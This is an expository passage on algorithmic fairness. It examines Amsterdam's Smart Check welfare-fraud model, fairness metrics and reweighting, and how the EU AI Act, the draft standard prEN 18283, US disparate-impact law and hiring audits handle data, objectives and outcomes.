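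They argue that the missed rearrests do not necessarily harm society, because an arrest is a poor measure of a crime. In principle, a constraint can correct for this. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people in each of two groups reoffend. The police arrest all 30 in the first group and 10 innocent people as well, but only 20 of the 30 in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would make 20 mistakes about offending. Under demographic parity, it might flag 30 people in each group. If it had enough information to pick the real offenders, it would make no mistakes about offending, although its accuracy about arrests would fall by 10 points. If it instead dropped 10 people from the first group and added 10 from the second at random, it would make about 32 mistakes about offending. The constraint determines how many people the model flags in each group, but the model needs other information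 to identify the offenders.

The evidence on policing doesn't clearly support the corrections in the table. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests but only about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. If police overlook more offenders of other races, corrected records would show more reoffending among defendants of those races, but both constrained models labelled far fewer of them high-risk.

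Their better argument is that courts care mainly about violent crime, while the labels include arrests for minor offences. Failing to predict an arrest for drug possession may do the public little harm. But they don't compare the models' predictions with violent rearrests, and they acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They have shown that accuracy about rearrest is not the same as public safety, but they haven't tested whether the constrained models would keep the public equally safe.

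They also report that a standard model amplified the racial bias in its training data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.66 times as likely to get one from the model. The labels were Compas's own scores, so the result shows that a model trained to imitate Compas can exaggerate its disparities, but not that Compas exaggerates the bias in arrest records.

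Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) try to correct the target directly in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*. Their model predicts the decision that each person deserved, which nobody recorded, instead of the decision that the person received. Accuracy and fairness then no longer conflict, but the method needs strong assumptions. It would require that the lender's staff never approved an undeserving applicant from Dockside and never refused a deserving one from Hillside. It would also require information that helps to predict what applicants deserve but has no effect on how staff discriminate. The researchers provide ways to check how much the results change if these assumptions fail, but the lender's records can't show whether the assumptions are true.

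## How one city chose a criterion and what happened: Amsterdam's welfare check

Officials in Amsterdam had to choose among these criteria for Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation, much like the housing-benefit tool in the earlier examples. They began designing it in 2019, tested it for bias, repaired it, tried it on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it.

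The city also let outsiders follow each step. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wrote tests that city staff ran on the confidential records. The city sent back confusion matrices broken down by several applicant characteristics, including gender, citizenship and parenthood.

### What the model predicted

Amsterdam's caseworkers review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that city policy adviser Harry Bodaar gave for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city projected that the model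 would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Staff can therefore see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

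The model's target variable was "investigation worthiness", which it learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff had applied this label subjectively, so label bias was possible. The training data also covered only people someone had already decided to investigate. More than half of these cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

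That mismatch affects what a score means. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7 per cent of new applications do, and that faulty and correct applications otherwise look the same as before. In the training data, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Among new applications, the odds shrink in line with the base rate:

1.27 × (0.07/0.93) / (0.50/0.50) = 0.096

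That means the city would be flagging people who had about a 9 per cent chance of needing an investigation. The true share of faulty applications may not be 7 per cent, because caseworkers miss some and flag others needlessly, but any large drop in the base rate has a similar effect.

### Choosing the false positive share

In May 2022 the city issued a guide for its developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022). It says that bias comes mainly from the training data, though it also warns about target variables that nobody can observe directly, such as fraudulent behaviour. It reproduces a decision tree to help developers pick a criterion. Developers first decide whether they care about equal representation or equal errors, then whether they trust the labels, and then whether the system punishes or helps people.

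For a system that can hurt the people it selects, the tree leads to three measures: the false positive rate, the false discovery rate (1 minus precision) and the false positive share. The false positive share is the fraction of a whole group that the system wrongly flags:

false positive share = false positives / all members of the group

Smart Check's team chose the false positive share because investigations can harm people who have done nothing wrong, and the city wanted each group to bear that burden equally. The city thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The handbook points out that the false positive share also has a practical advantage. Its denominator is the size of the group, so it can be calculated without knowing how many faulty applications the model missed.

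Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the four measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and one is worse for Dutch applicants, although all four describe the same decisions. The figures imply base rates of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. These rates are close to the proportions in the training data, so the table is a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

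These base rates show a weakness in the city's criterion. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the fraction of its members who did nothing wrong. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent, matching the Dutch one, a non-Dutch applicant with a correct form would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant, because a smaller fraction of non-Dutch applicants had correct forms.

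The choice also depended on the labels being trustworthy. The handbook's decision tree directs developers who distrust their labels away from all three measures. According to the handbook, most datasets have trustworthy labels, but the city had reasons to doubt its own.

### Reweighting the past investigations

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

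The team ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before launching a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To repair the model, the team reweighted its training data by nationality. Among cases that investigators had labelled worthy of investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The standard formula from the firefighter example shows how this works, though the city's actual weights may have differed. Suppose investigators had labelled 45 per cent of 600 Western cases and 65 per cent of 400 non-Western cases as worthy of investigation.

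| Training cases | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy of investigation | 270 | 1.18 | 318 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 0.85 | 282 |
| Non-Western, worthy of investigation | 260 | 0.82 | 212 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 1.34 | 188 |

After weighting, 53 per cent of each group carries the label. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the weighting makes the model less likely to learn to penalise features that are more common among non-Western applicants. As with any weights, the team could have achieved much the same thing by copying or removing cases.

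In testing, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western nationals. It was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, according to the city's internal tests. The team did not try to correct any other disparity, and reweighting widened at least one, between full-time parents and other applicants. The parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

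Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports calls this mathematically guaranteed, and writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another if base rates differ. This overstates the impossibility result, which still allows several gaps to shrink together.

In the first model, flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch ones. If a repair removes 4 wrong flags and 4 right ones from every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the two groups' false positive shares become equal, but the non-Dutch false discovery rate falls to 30 per cent, further below the Dutch rate of 40 per cent.

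Suppose better information lets the model catch 8 more faulty applications among every 100 Dutch applicants and avoid 2 wrong flags among every 100 non-Dutch ones. The base rates stay the same, but all four gaps between the groups shrink. The gap in flagging rates falls from 18.5 percentage points to 8.5, in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 1.5, in false positive shares from 4.0 to 2.0, and in false positive rates from 18.0 to 13.1. Amsterdam's repair used weights, which add no information, so a trade-off was likely but not inevitable.

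### The 2023 pilot

Before the pilot, the city wrote in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised that one enforcement employee would decide whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another would investigate it, and someone from a different department would make the final decision.

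The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but they increased, and the share that were warranted barely rose.

The city's evaluation was more favorable to the model. openresearch.amsterdam, a website that documents the project, reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would have left no direct comparison on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application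 alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its account is easier to check. However, it relied on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of its own analysis.

Lighthouse Reports plausibly thinks that flags increased because the threshold was too low, since a much larger share of the training cases than of ordinary applications had deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold.

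Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias. If the 2023 applicants differed from those in the earlier test, weights that suited the earlier group may have overcorrected for the later one. The new pattern also resembled the caseworkers' own, but that may be a coincidence.

Chance could account for some of it too. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. Women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model had made twice as many errors in each group, chance would be a much weaker explanation. A pilot of this size may have been too small to show whether the model discriminated.

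In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about one more year to test and refine the model.

### The people who did not want it

In March 2022, well before the pilot, the city's Participation Council advised it to end Smart Check. The council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had first heard about the project in the autumn of 2021. It argued that using age to predict wrongdoing was discriminatory, that the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that all this was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

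The developers responded by removing age and other variables that could introduce bias, and by taking more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. Those changes answered the first objection and part of the second, but not the third, which would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model. openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project, and the council did influence the model's features. But the city went ahead with the model even though the council had asked it not to build it.

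De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, and said its members were afraid of another scandal. That fear would have been reasonable after the scandal that brought down the Dutch cabinet. But Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates also wanted the city to deal with practical problems in the welfare system: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

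The city's defence has some merit. It consulted outside experts, measured its caseworkers' bias as well as the model's, disclosed the system to journalists and stopped when the results were poor. A spokesperson added that national law requires municipalities to punish people and leaves them limited room for a more trusting system. The effort cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

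Ending the pilot did not end the unfairness either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported an internal analysis which found that the fraud unit of UWV, a benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

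### What each review would have caught

A data audit could have found the most obvious technical faults before the pilot. It would have shown that the training cases came only from past investigations and that far too many were labelled "investigation worthy". If several investigators had judged the same old files without knowing the applicants' nationality, the auditor could also have measured how much they disagreed about that label. The city could then have adjusted the threshold and perhaps dropped the unreliable labels. None of this would have answered the council's objection to searching everyone's data for a small number of fraudulent applications.

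A review of the objective would have started with the target. An application can deserve investigation because of fraud, an honest mistake or missing paperwork, and those call for different responses. The reviewer would also have asked why the city wanted equal false positive shares by nationality but set no limit for parents, and how many needless investigations it would accept to find one serious error. The target also left out people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find those people. Such an algorithm would have used much of the same technology for a different purpose.

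De Zwart also warned that balancing errors by migration background could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes. An outcome audit could look for this unfairness, but each subdivision leaves fewer people to count. The city's outcome audits found the first model's bias against migrants and gave the city enough reason to stop the pilot, although they could not establish the cause.

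Only an institutional review would have properly treated the council's objection as a reason to decide whether to build the model before deciding how. It would have compared Smart Check with other uses of the money, such as the extra staff for personal contact that city councillor Elisabeth IJmker discussed with a colleague. IJmker and other councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years. A broader review could also have examined whether investigations needed to be so intrusive, though national law would have limited what the city could change.

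People still disagree about whether governments should do this kind of screening at all. In June 2026, Amnesty International wanted a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wanted public bodies to stop using them without waiting for one (van Trigt, 2026). A ban would leave caseworkers to do the screening. Amsterdam promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

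## What laws, standards and audits now require reviewers to examine

Amsterdam largely decided for itself what Smart Check should predict, which errors to compare and which groups to protect. From December 2027, European Union law will require a city that builds a similar system to document most of those choices. Under American law, organisations generally make these choices themselves and are assessed on the results afterwards. Most of the instruments in the table cover data and outcomes in much more detail than whether the objective is acceptable.

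| Instrument | Data | Objective | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Origin, labels, gaps, coverage, likely biases | Assumptions about what the data measure | Only effects on later data |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Sources, selection, labelling | What the system is designed to optimise for | Accuracy by group, possible discrimination |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nothing | How the deployer will use the system | Likely harms, oversight, complaints |
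| Draft EU standard prEN 18283 | Tests required | Design choices that cause unwanted bias | Tests of outputs required, tests of real-world effects recommended |
| US disparate-impact law | Nothing specific | Whether a business need justifies the practice | Selection rates by group |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Nothing | Nothing | Selection rates by sex and race |
| US university ethics boards | Consent, privacy | Whether the study's benefits justify its risks | Effects on participants |
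| NeurIPS ethics review | Consent, privacy | Nothing specific | Possible harms to society |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Sources, quality | Reasons for automating | How serious and reversible the effects are |

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, which include decisions about jobs, credit, education and welfare. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it, so a city that builds and uses its own fraud model has both sets of duties.

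The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. A few days before they did, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

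A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A lender could launch a model in November 2027, keep using it for years, and argue that retraining it on newer records doesn't change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The rules on data cover much of what an ordinary data audit does. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what is missing, and whether biases could lead to discrimination. They must pay particular attention to outputs that influence later inputs, as patrols did in the policing example.

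Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The makers of the health algorithm would have had to write down their assumption that cost measures the need for care, and somebody might then have questioned it. The data must also suit the system's intended purpose. A reviewer could have objected to cost records if the makers had described that purpose as finding patients who need help, but the same records would have been fine if they had described it as predicting cost. Because providers describe the purpose themselves, they influence how far Article 10 reaches.

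The imaginary city that stops paying households unlikely to appeal would have little trouble meeting Article 10, since complete and accurate records of past appeals would help it predict which households won't appeal. Discrimination law might not help those households either. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most such laws protect people only on listed grounds, such as skin colour, and don't apply when a system sorts people into new groups unrelated to those grounds.

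Checking for ethnic discrimination requires data on ethnic origin, which European privacy law restricts. Previously, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extended this exception to deployers and the makers of other AI systems, who may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The new rule doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias.

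They also must not share the data with anyone else, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor. Amsterdam avoided this kind of problem by running Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and releasing only the totals.

### Writing down the objective

The Act comes closest to requiring a review of the objective in its documentation requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to document "what the system is designed to optimise for", the reasons for their main design choices, and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's technical requirements. Providers must also report accuracy for particular groups, explain how they measured possible discrimination, and explain why their performance metrics are appropriate.

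This would spare reviewers much of the work that Elzayn and colleagues had to do when they inferred the tax agency's objective from government documents and simulations. But Annex IV requires the provider only to describe the objective, not to show that it is acceptable. A lender could meet the requirement by writing that its model maximises profit and explaining why its measure of accuracy suits that aim. Annex IV also doesn't expressly require the provider to say which other targets it considered, so CarCorp might not have had to mention that it once planned to predict dealers' decisions.

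Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt.

The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

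This list covers some of the concerns raised by Amsterdam's Participation Council. The city would have had to say who might be harmed by a needless investigation and how they could complain. The list addresses less fully the council's objection that the whole project was disproportionate. None of the six parts requires the deployer to compare the system with other ways of reaching the goal, or to let the people affected take part in the decision, as Ragnedda and Ruiu's power test would.

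The 2026 regulation lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. This should reduce the repetition Weerts's interviewees complained about, though a privacy assessment may contain little about whether errors affect some groups more than others. The regulation also lets equality bodies ask the market surveillance authority for documents created under the Act, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could therefore read a lender's stated objective without suing the lender first.

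### The draft standard on bias

Article 10 requires providers to look for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it or how much is too much. A technical standard, prEN 18283, is meant to fill that gap. It is being drafted by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the European Commission formally requested it to help organisations apply the rules on data. Companies don't have to follow a European standard, but once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, those that do are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

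The draft became available for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its main steps. The provider identifies groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it chooses a metric and justifies the choice, since, according to the draft, no system can do best on every metric at once. It sets its error tolerances before testing, so it cannot raise them after seeing a bad result. All this goes into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

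The provider then has to show that the system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until a test proves otherwise. This makes a large difference in small tests. Suppose the city allows the false positive rates of its two districts to differ by at most 5 percentage points. It tests 400 correct applications from each district, and the model wrongly flags 40 (10 per cent) in the north and 56 (14 per cent) in the south. The 4-point gap is within the tolerance, but with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 8.5 points.

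A reviewer who presumes that the model is fair would pass it, because the test hasn't shown a real difference, but one who wants proof that the gap is under 5 points would not. If the rates stayed the same, the city would need more than 8,000 correct applications from each district to provide that proof. Amsterdam's whole pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications, so a city could find a strict version of this rule very hard to satisfy unless it allowed a larger gap.

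Providers must test the data and the system's outputs, but the draft only recommends testing what happens to people in the real world. For the housing-benefit model, the required tests would cover the scores and flags, but not whether investigators treat flagged households differently in the north and the south, or how many families fall behind on rent while they wait. The racial gap that Stevenson found in Kentucky arose at this later stage.

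The standard covers bias that results from design choices in the algorithm as well as bias from data, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the page defines the standard's subject as including "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. A lender that has specified profit as its aim might not regard its refusals in Dockside as unwanted. The Charter gives a reviewer some basis for disagreeing, because its grounds of discrimination include social origin and property as well as race and sex. The lender would at least have to consider whether poorer applicants were at risk.

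StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* says that a companion draft, prEN 18284, will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. No equivalent measures exist for a training objective.

Napolitano mainly objects that applicants won't see any of these choices. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves without an outside audit. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which fairness metric the provider chose or how much error it would accept. Discovering discrimination will still depend on somebody investigating, as a campaign group did with Facebook's job advertisements.

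### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under American disparate-impact law, a claimant first shows that a practice, such as using a particular scoring model, disadvantages a protected group. The organisation can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by showing that there was a "less discriminatory alternative", meaning one that would have served the same need with less effect on the group.

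The second step allows a limited review of the objective. A court can ask whether the practice really serves the business, but it doesn't ask whether the business should pursue a different goal. A lender whose model accurately predicts repayment has a strong answer, even if it refuses 70 of the 100 applicants from Dockside.

Relman Colfax conducted such a search when it investigated the lender Upstart, and found an alternative that was less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate. According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, the firm argued that the loss of accuracy was small enough for the two models to count as equivalent. The law has no exact rule on this, so it remains unclear whether Upstart would have had to adopt the alternative.

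The investigators rejected the usual technical methods for reducing bias before they began. Many of these methods use race to train the model or set its thresholds, and they feared this could break fair-lending law. They could use race to compare finished models, but they didn't want it to shape any model directly. This concern discourages American reviewers from adding a fairness constraint to the objective, even when a constraint might work better than removing features. Black and colleagues think reviewers could avoid the problem by changing other steps in development and using race only to check the results.

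### When a search has gone far enough

A company searching for a less discriminatory model can always train one more, so it needs to know when it may stop. Regulators haven't given a consistent answer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, note that the US housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule an alternative out.

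Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. Training usually involves chance, for example in the order in which the computer sees the cases, so repeating it can produce models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. The company trains models one after another and keeps the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. It may stop when

*b* × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ *c*

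Here *c* is the cost of training another model, and *b* is the value the company places on reducing the gap by one unit. The company can't know the expected reduction, so the method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that the true figure is very unlikely to exceed. When this limit falls below *c*/*b*, the company can show a court evidence that further searching would achieve little.

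A lender that spends $1,000 on each additional model and values each percentage point cut from the gap at $20,000 can stop when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.05 points. In tests on public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that the gain from each new model had dropped to hundredths of a per cent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than ten. This kind of search can therefore be quite cheap.

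But the lender chooses *b*. If it values a percentage point at only $2,000, it can stop as soon as the expected reduction falls below half a point. The certificate would be mathematically correct in both cases, so a court would also need to examine the value the lender placed on fairness.

Repeating the training doesn't change the target either. If the makers of the health algorithm had trained it 60 times, all 60 models would have predicted cost. Hays and colleagues present their method as one part of a larger search, and say that a company that knows when to stop retraining can spend the effort on other parts of the process.

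### Code, data and design

The legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe argues that lawyers should stop treating AI bias as a single problem. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), separates three causes of bias and matches each with a legal theory.

| Cause | Example | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Somebody wrote a discriminatory rule | Disparate treatment |
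| Data | The system learned a pattern from biased records | Disparate impact |
| Design | Nobody tested the choice of features or target for discrimination | A duty to investigate |

Eboigbe calls the last of these theories underdeveloped. If that is right, American law is least prepared for the fault in the health algorithm, where the makers chose a bad target and didn't notice. The division also matters to defendants, because an argument that works against one claim may be useless or harmful against another. A lender could answer a disparate-treatment claim by saying that nobody wrote a rule about race and the model learned the pattern from old decisions. In a disparate-impact case, the same statement would help explain how the lender's model disadvantages Black applicants.

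In practice, the categories overlap. Eboigbe counts the choice of features as design, yet investigators assessed the features of Upstart's model under disparate-impact law. A claimant under that law must identify the practice that caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove whether the fault began in the data or the target.

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its civil rights regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Neither change repealed the statute that lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

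Some states have moved the other way. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including how thorough the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups.

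### Hiring audits that pool too much

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool.

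The law sets no minimum for these ratios, so a tool can't fail the audit. It also doesn't require auditors to examine what the tool was built to predict or how well it predicts it, so a tool that decided at random, like Narayanan's coin toss, would produce excellent results.

A Stanford University study found another weakness in audits of this kind. The researchers followed 3.4 million people who made 4 million applications for 1,700 positions (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). One vendor's software screened every application. Earlier research had averaged the results across all of a vendor's positions, but the Stanford team looked at each position separately.

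The averages can hide a great deal. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs.

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Finance | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

An audit of the pooled results would show perfect equality, even though Black applicants for the finance job are half as likely to advance. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, says the real results roughly followed this pattern. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position and found that 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the software selected too few people from their group. If the software had advanced them at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,000 more applications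 would have gone forward.

The four-fifths rule is a rough test, and among 1,700 positions some will fail it by chance, especially where few people from a group applied. The percentages don't measure how many people suffered illegal discrimination, but they do show that whether an audit finds a problem can depend on which records it combines. American employment law treats each position separately, while New York's rules allow an employer, in some circumstances, to rely on an audit that combines several employers' records.

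The study compares selection rates, so it can't show whether the software's training data or its target caused the gaps. Finding the cause would require access to the vendor. A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, may make vendors easier to hold responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination after companies using its software rejected him more than 100 times. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. Bana still warns employers that they bear most of the legal risk.

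### What ethics boards ask

University ethics boards protect the people who take part in research. Under US federal rules, a board checks that researchers keep risks to participants low and justified by the likely benefits, choose participants fairly, and get informed consent where the rules require it. Carnegie Mellon University's board, for example, approved Black and colleagues' classroom exercise, and students could opt out of having their answers collected for research.

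Under the same rules, boards should not weigh the possible long-term effects of applying the research findings. A board could therefore ask whether the people in a face dataset agreed to be photographed, but it would not normally consider what police might later do with a model trained on their faces. If researchers use only existing records that don't identify anyone, such as anonymous loan records for training a lending model, the rules may not require a review.

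Conferences do consider wider effects, but only after researchers have finished the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist that covers their treatment of human participants and the harm their work could do to society. Reviewers with concerns about, for example, discrimination or privacy can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers. This process could prompt the inventor of a new scoring method to discuss who might misuse it, but the reviewers have no authority over a bank that later adopts the method and chooses its own target.

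Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is better suited to examining the objective because it applies to the organisation that will use the system. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire before they launch an automated system for making administrative decisions. It covers why the department wants to automate, what kind of decision is involved, where the data come from, and how serious, lasting and reversible the effects on people could be. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels, such as outside review and more human involvement.

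The department can lower its score by taking precautions, such as consulting people and planning data quality checks. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, its impact score falls by 15 per cent. A score of 58 per cent would fall to 49.3 per cent, which moves the system from the third level to the second. A department could thus face lighter requirements for planning good data checks, even though it had not changed what the system was built to predict.

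## Who may judge whether an objective is fair

In Canada's questionnaire, a department explains why it wants to automate a decision, but the department still chooses what its system will predict. There is a serious argument for leaving that choice to the department. A lender will usually want to correct its labels if a data auditor finds that a fifth of them are wrong. But the lender hasn't made a mistake if a reviewer tells it that repayment is the wrong goal. The reviewer wants it to replace a lawful goal with a different one, though the reviewer neither supplied the money nor was elected.

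This mandate objection is stronger when the system belongs to a government. If an elected council decides to look for overpayments and not underpayments, a reviewer who blocks the model overrules the people voters chose. Narayanan describes how fairness advocates can end up doing this. Because arguments about redistribution are bitterly partisan, advocates are tempted to recast them as technical questions that experts can settle, which he calls "a back door for values". He recalls Solon Barocas's warning in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way.

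Data auditors also make value judgements, for instance when they decide which groups to count, but they can usually do their job without telling an organisation that its objective is wrong.

### Disclosure, reasons and veto

A reviewer might have the power to make an organisation disclose its objective, to make it justify that objective, or to veto it. A lender can keep its objective even if it has to disclose that its model maximises profit or explain why the model ignores what borrowers gain, though the explanation may embarrass it into changing. Only a veto takes the decision away from the organisation, so the mandate objection applies mainly to vetoes. Disclosure has drawbacks too, but they are often small. A tax agency has good reason to hide exactly how it picks returns to audit, but it could say whether it is looking for wrongly claimed credits or for unpaid tax without revealing much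 about its method.

The organisation that owns the decision has the best claim to propose an objective, because it knows its costs and loses money if the model fails. But it is a poor judge of complaints, because its accounts don't record what the people it turns away lose. Professional reviewers can see problems that managers miss, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they questioned the use of cost as a proxy for illness. Reviewers therefore have a good claim to disclosure and reasons, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much a refused applicant's loss should count against a shareholder's gain.

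Courts and regulators have a mandate, but they can enforce only the prohibitions already in law. Elected bodies can change the law, and in *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) wants democratic control of objectives at many levels of society. Yet a parliament can't examine every model, and a majority may accept harm to a minority. A new government may also reverse its predecessor's policy, as the Trump administration did with disparate-impact enforcement.

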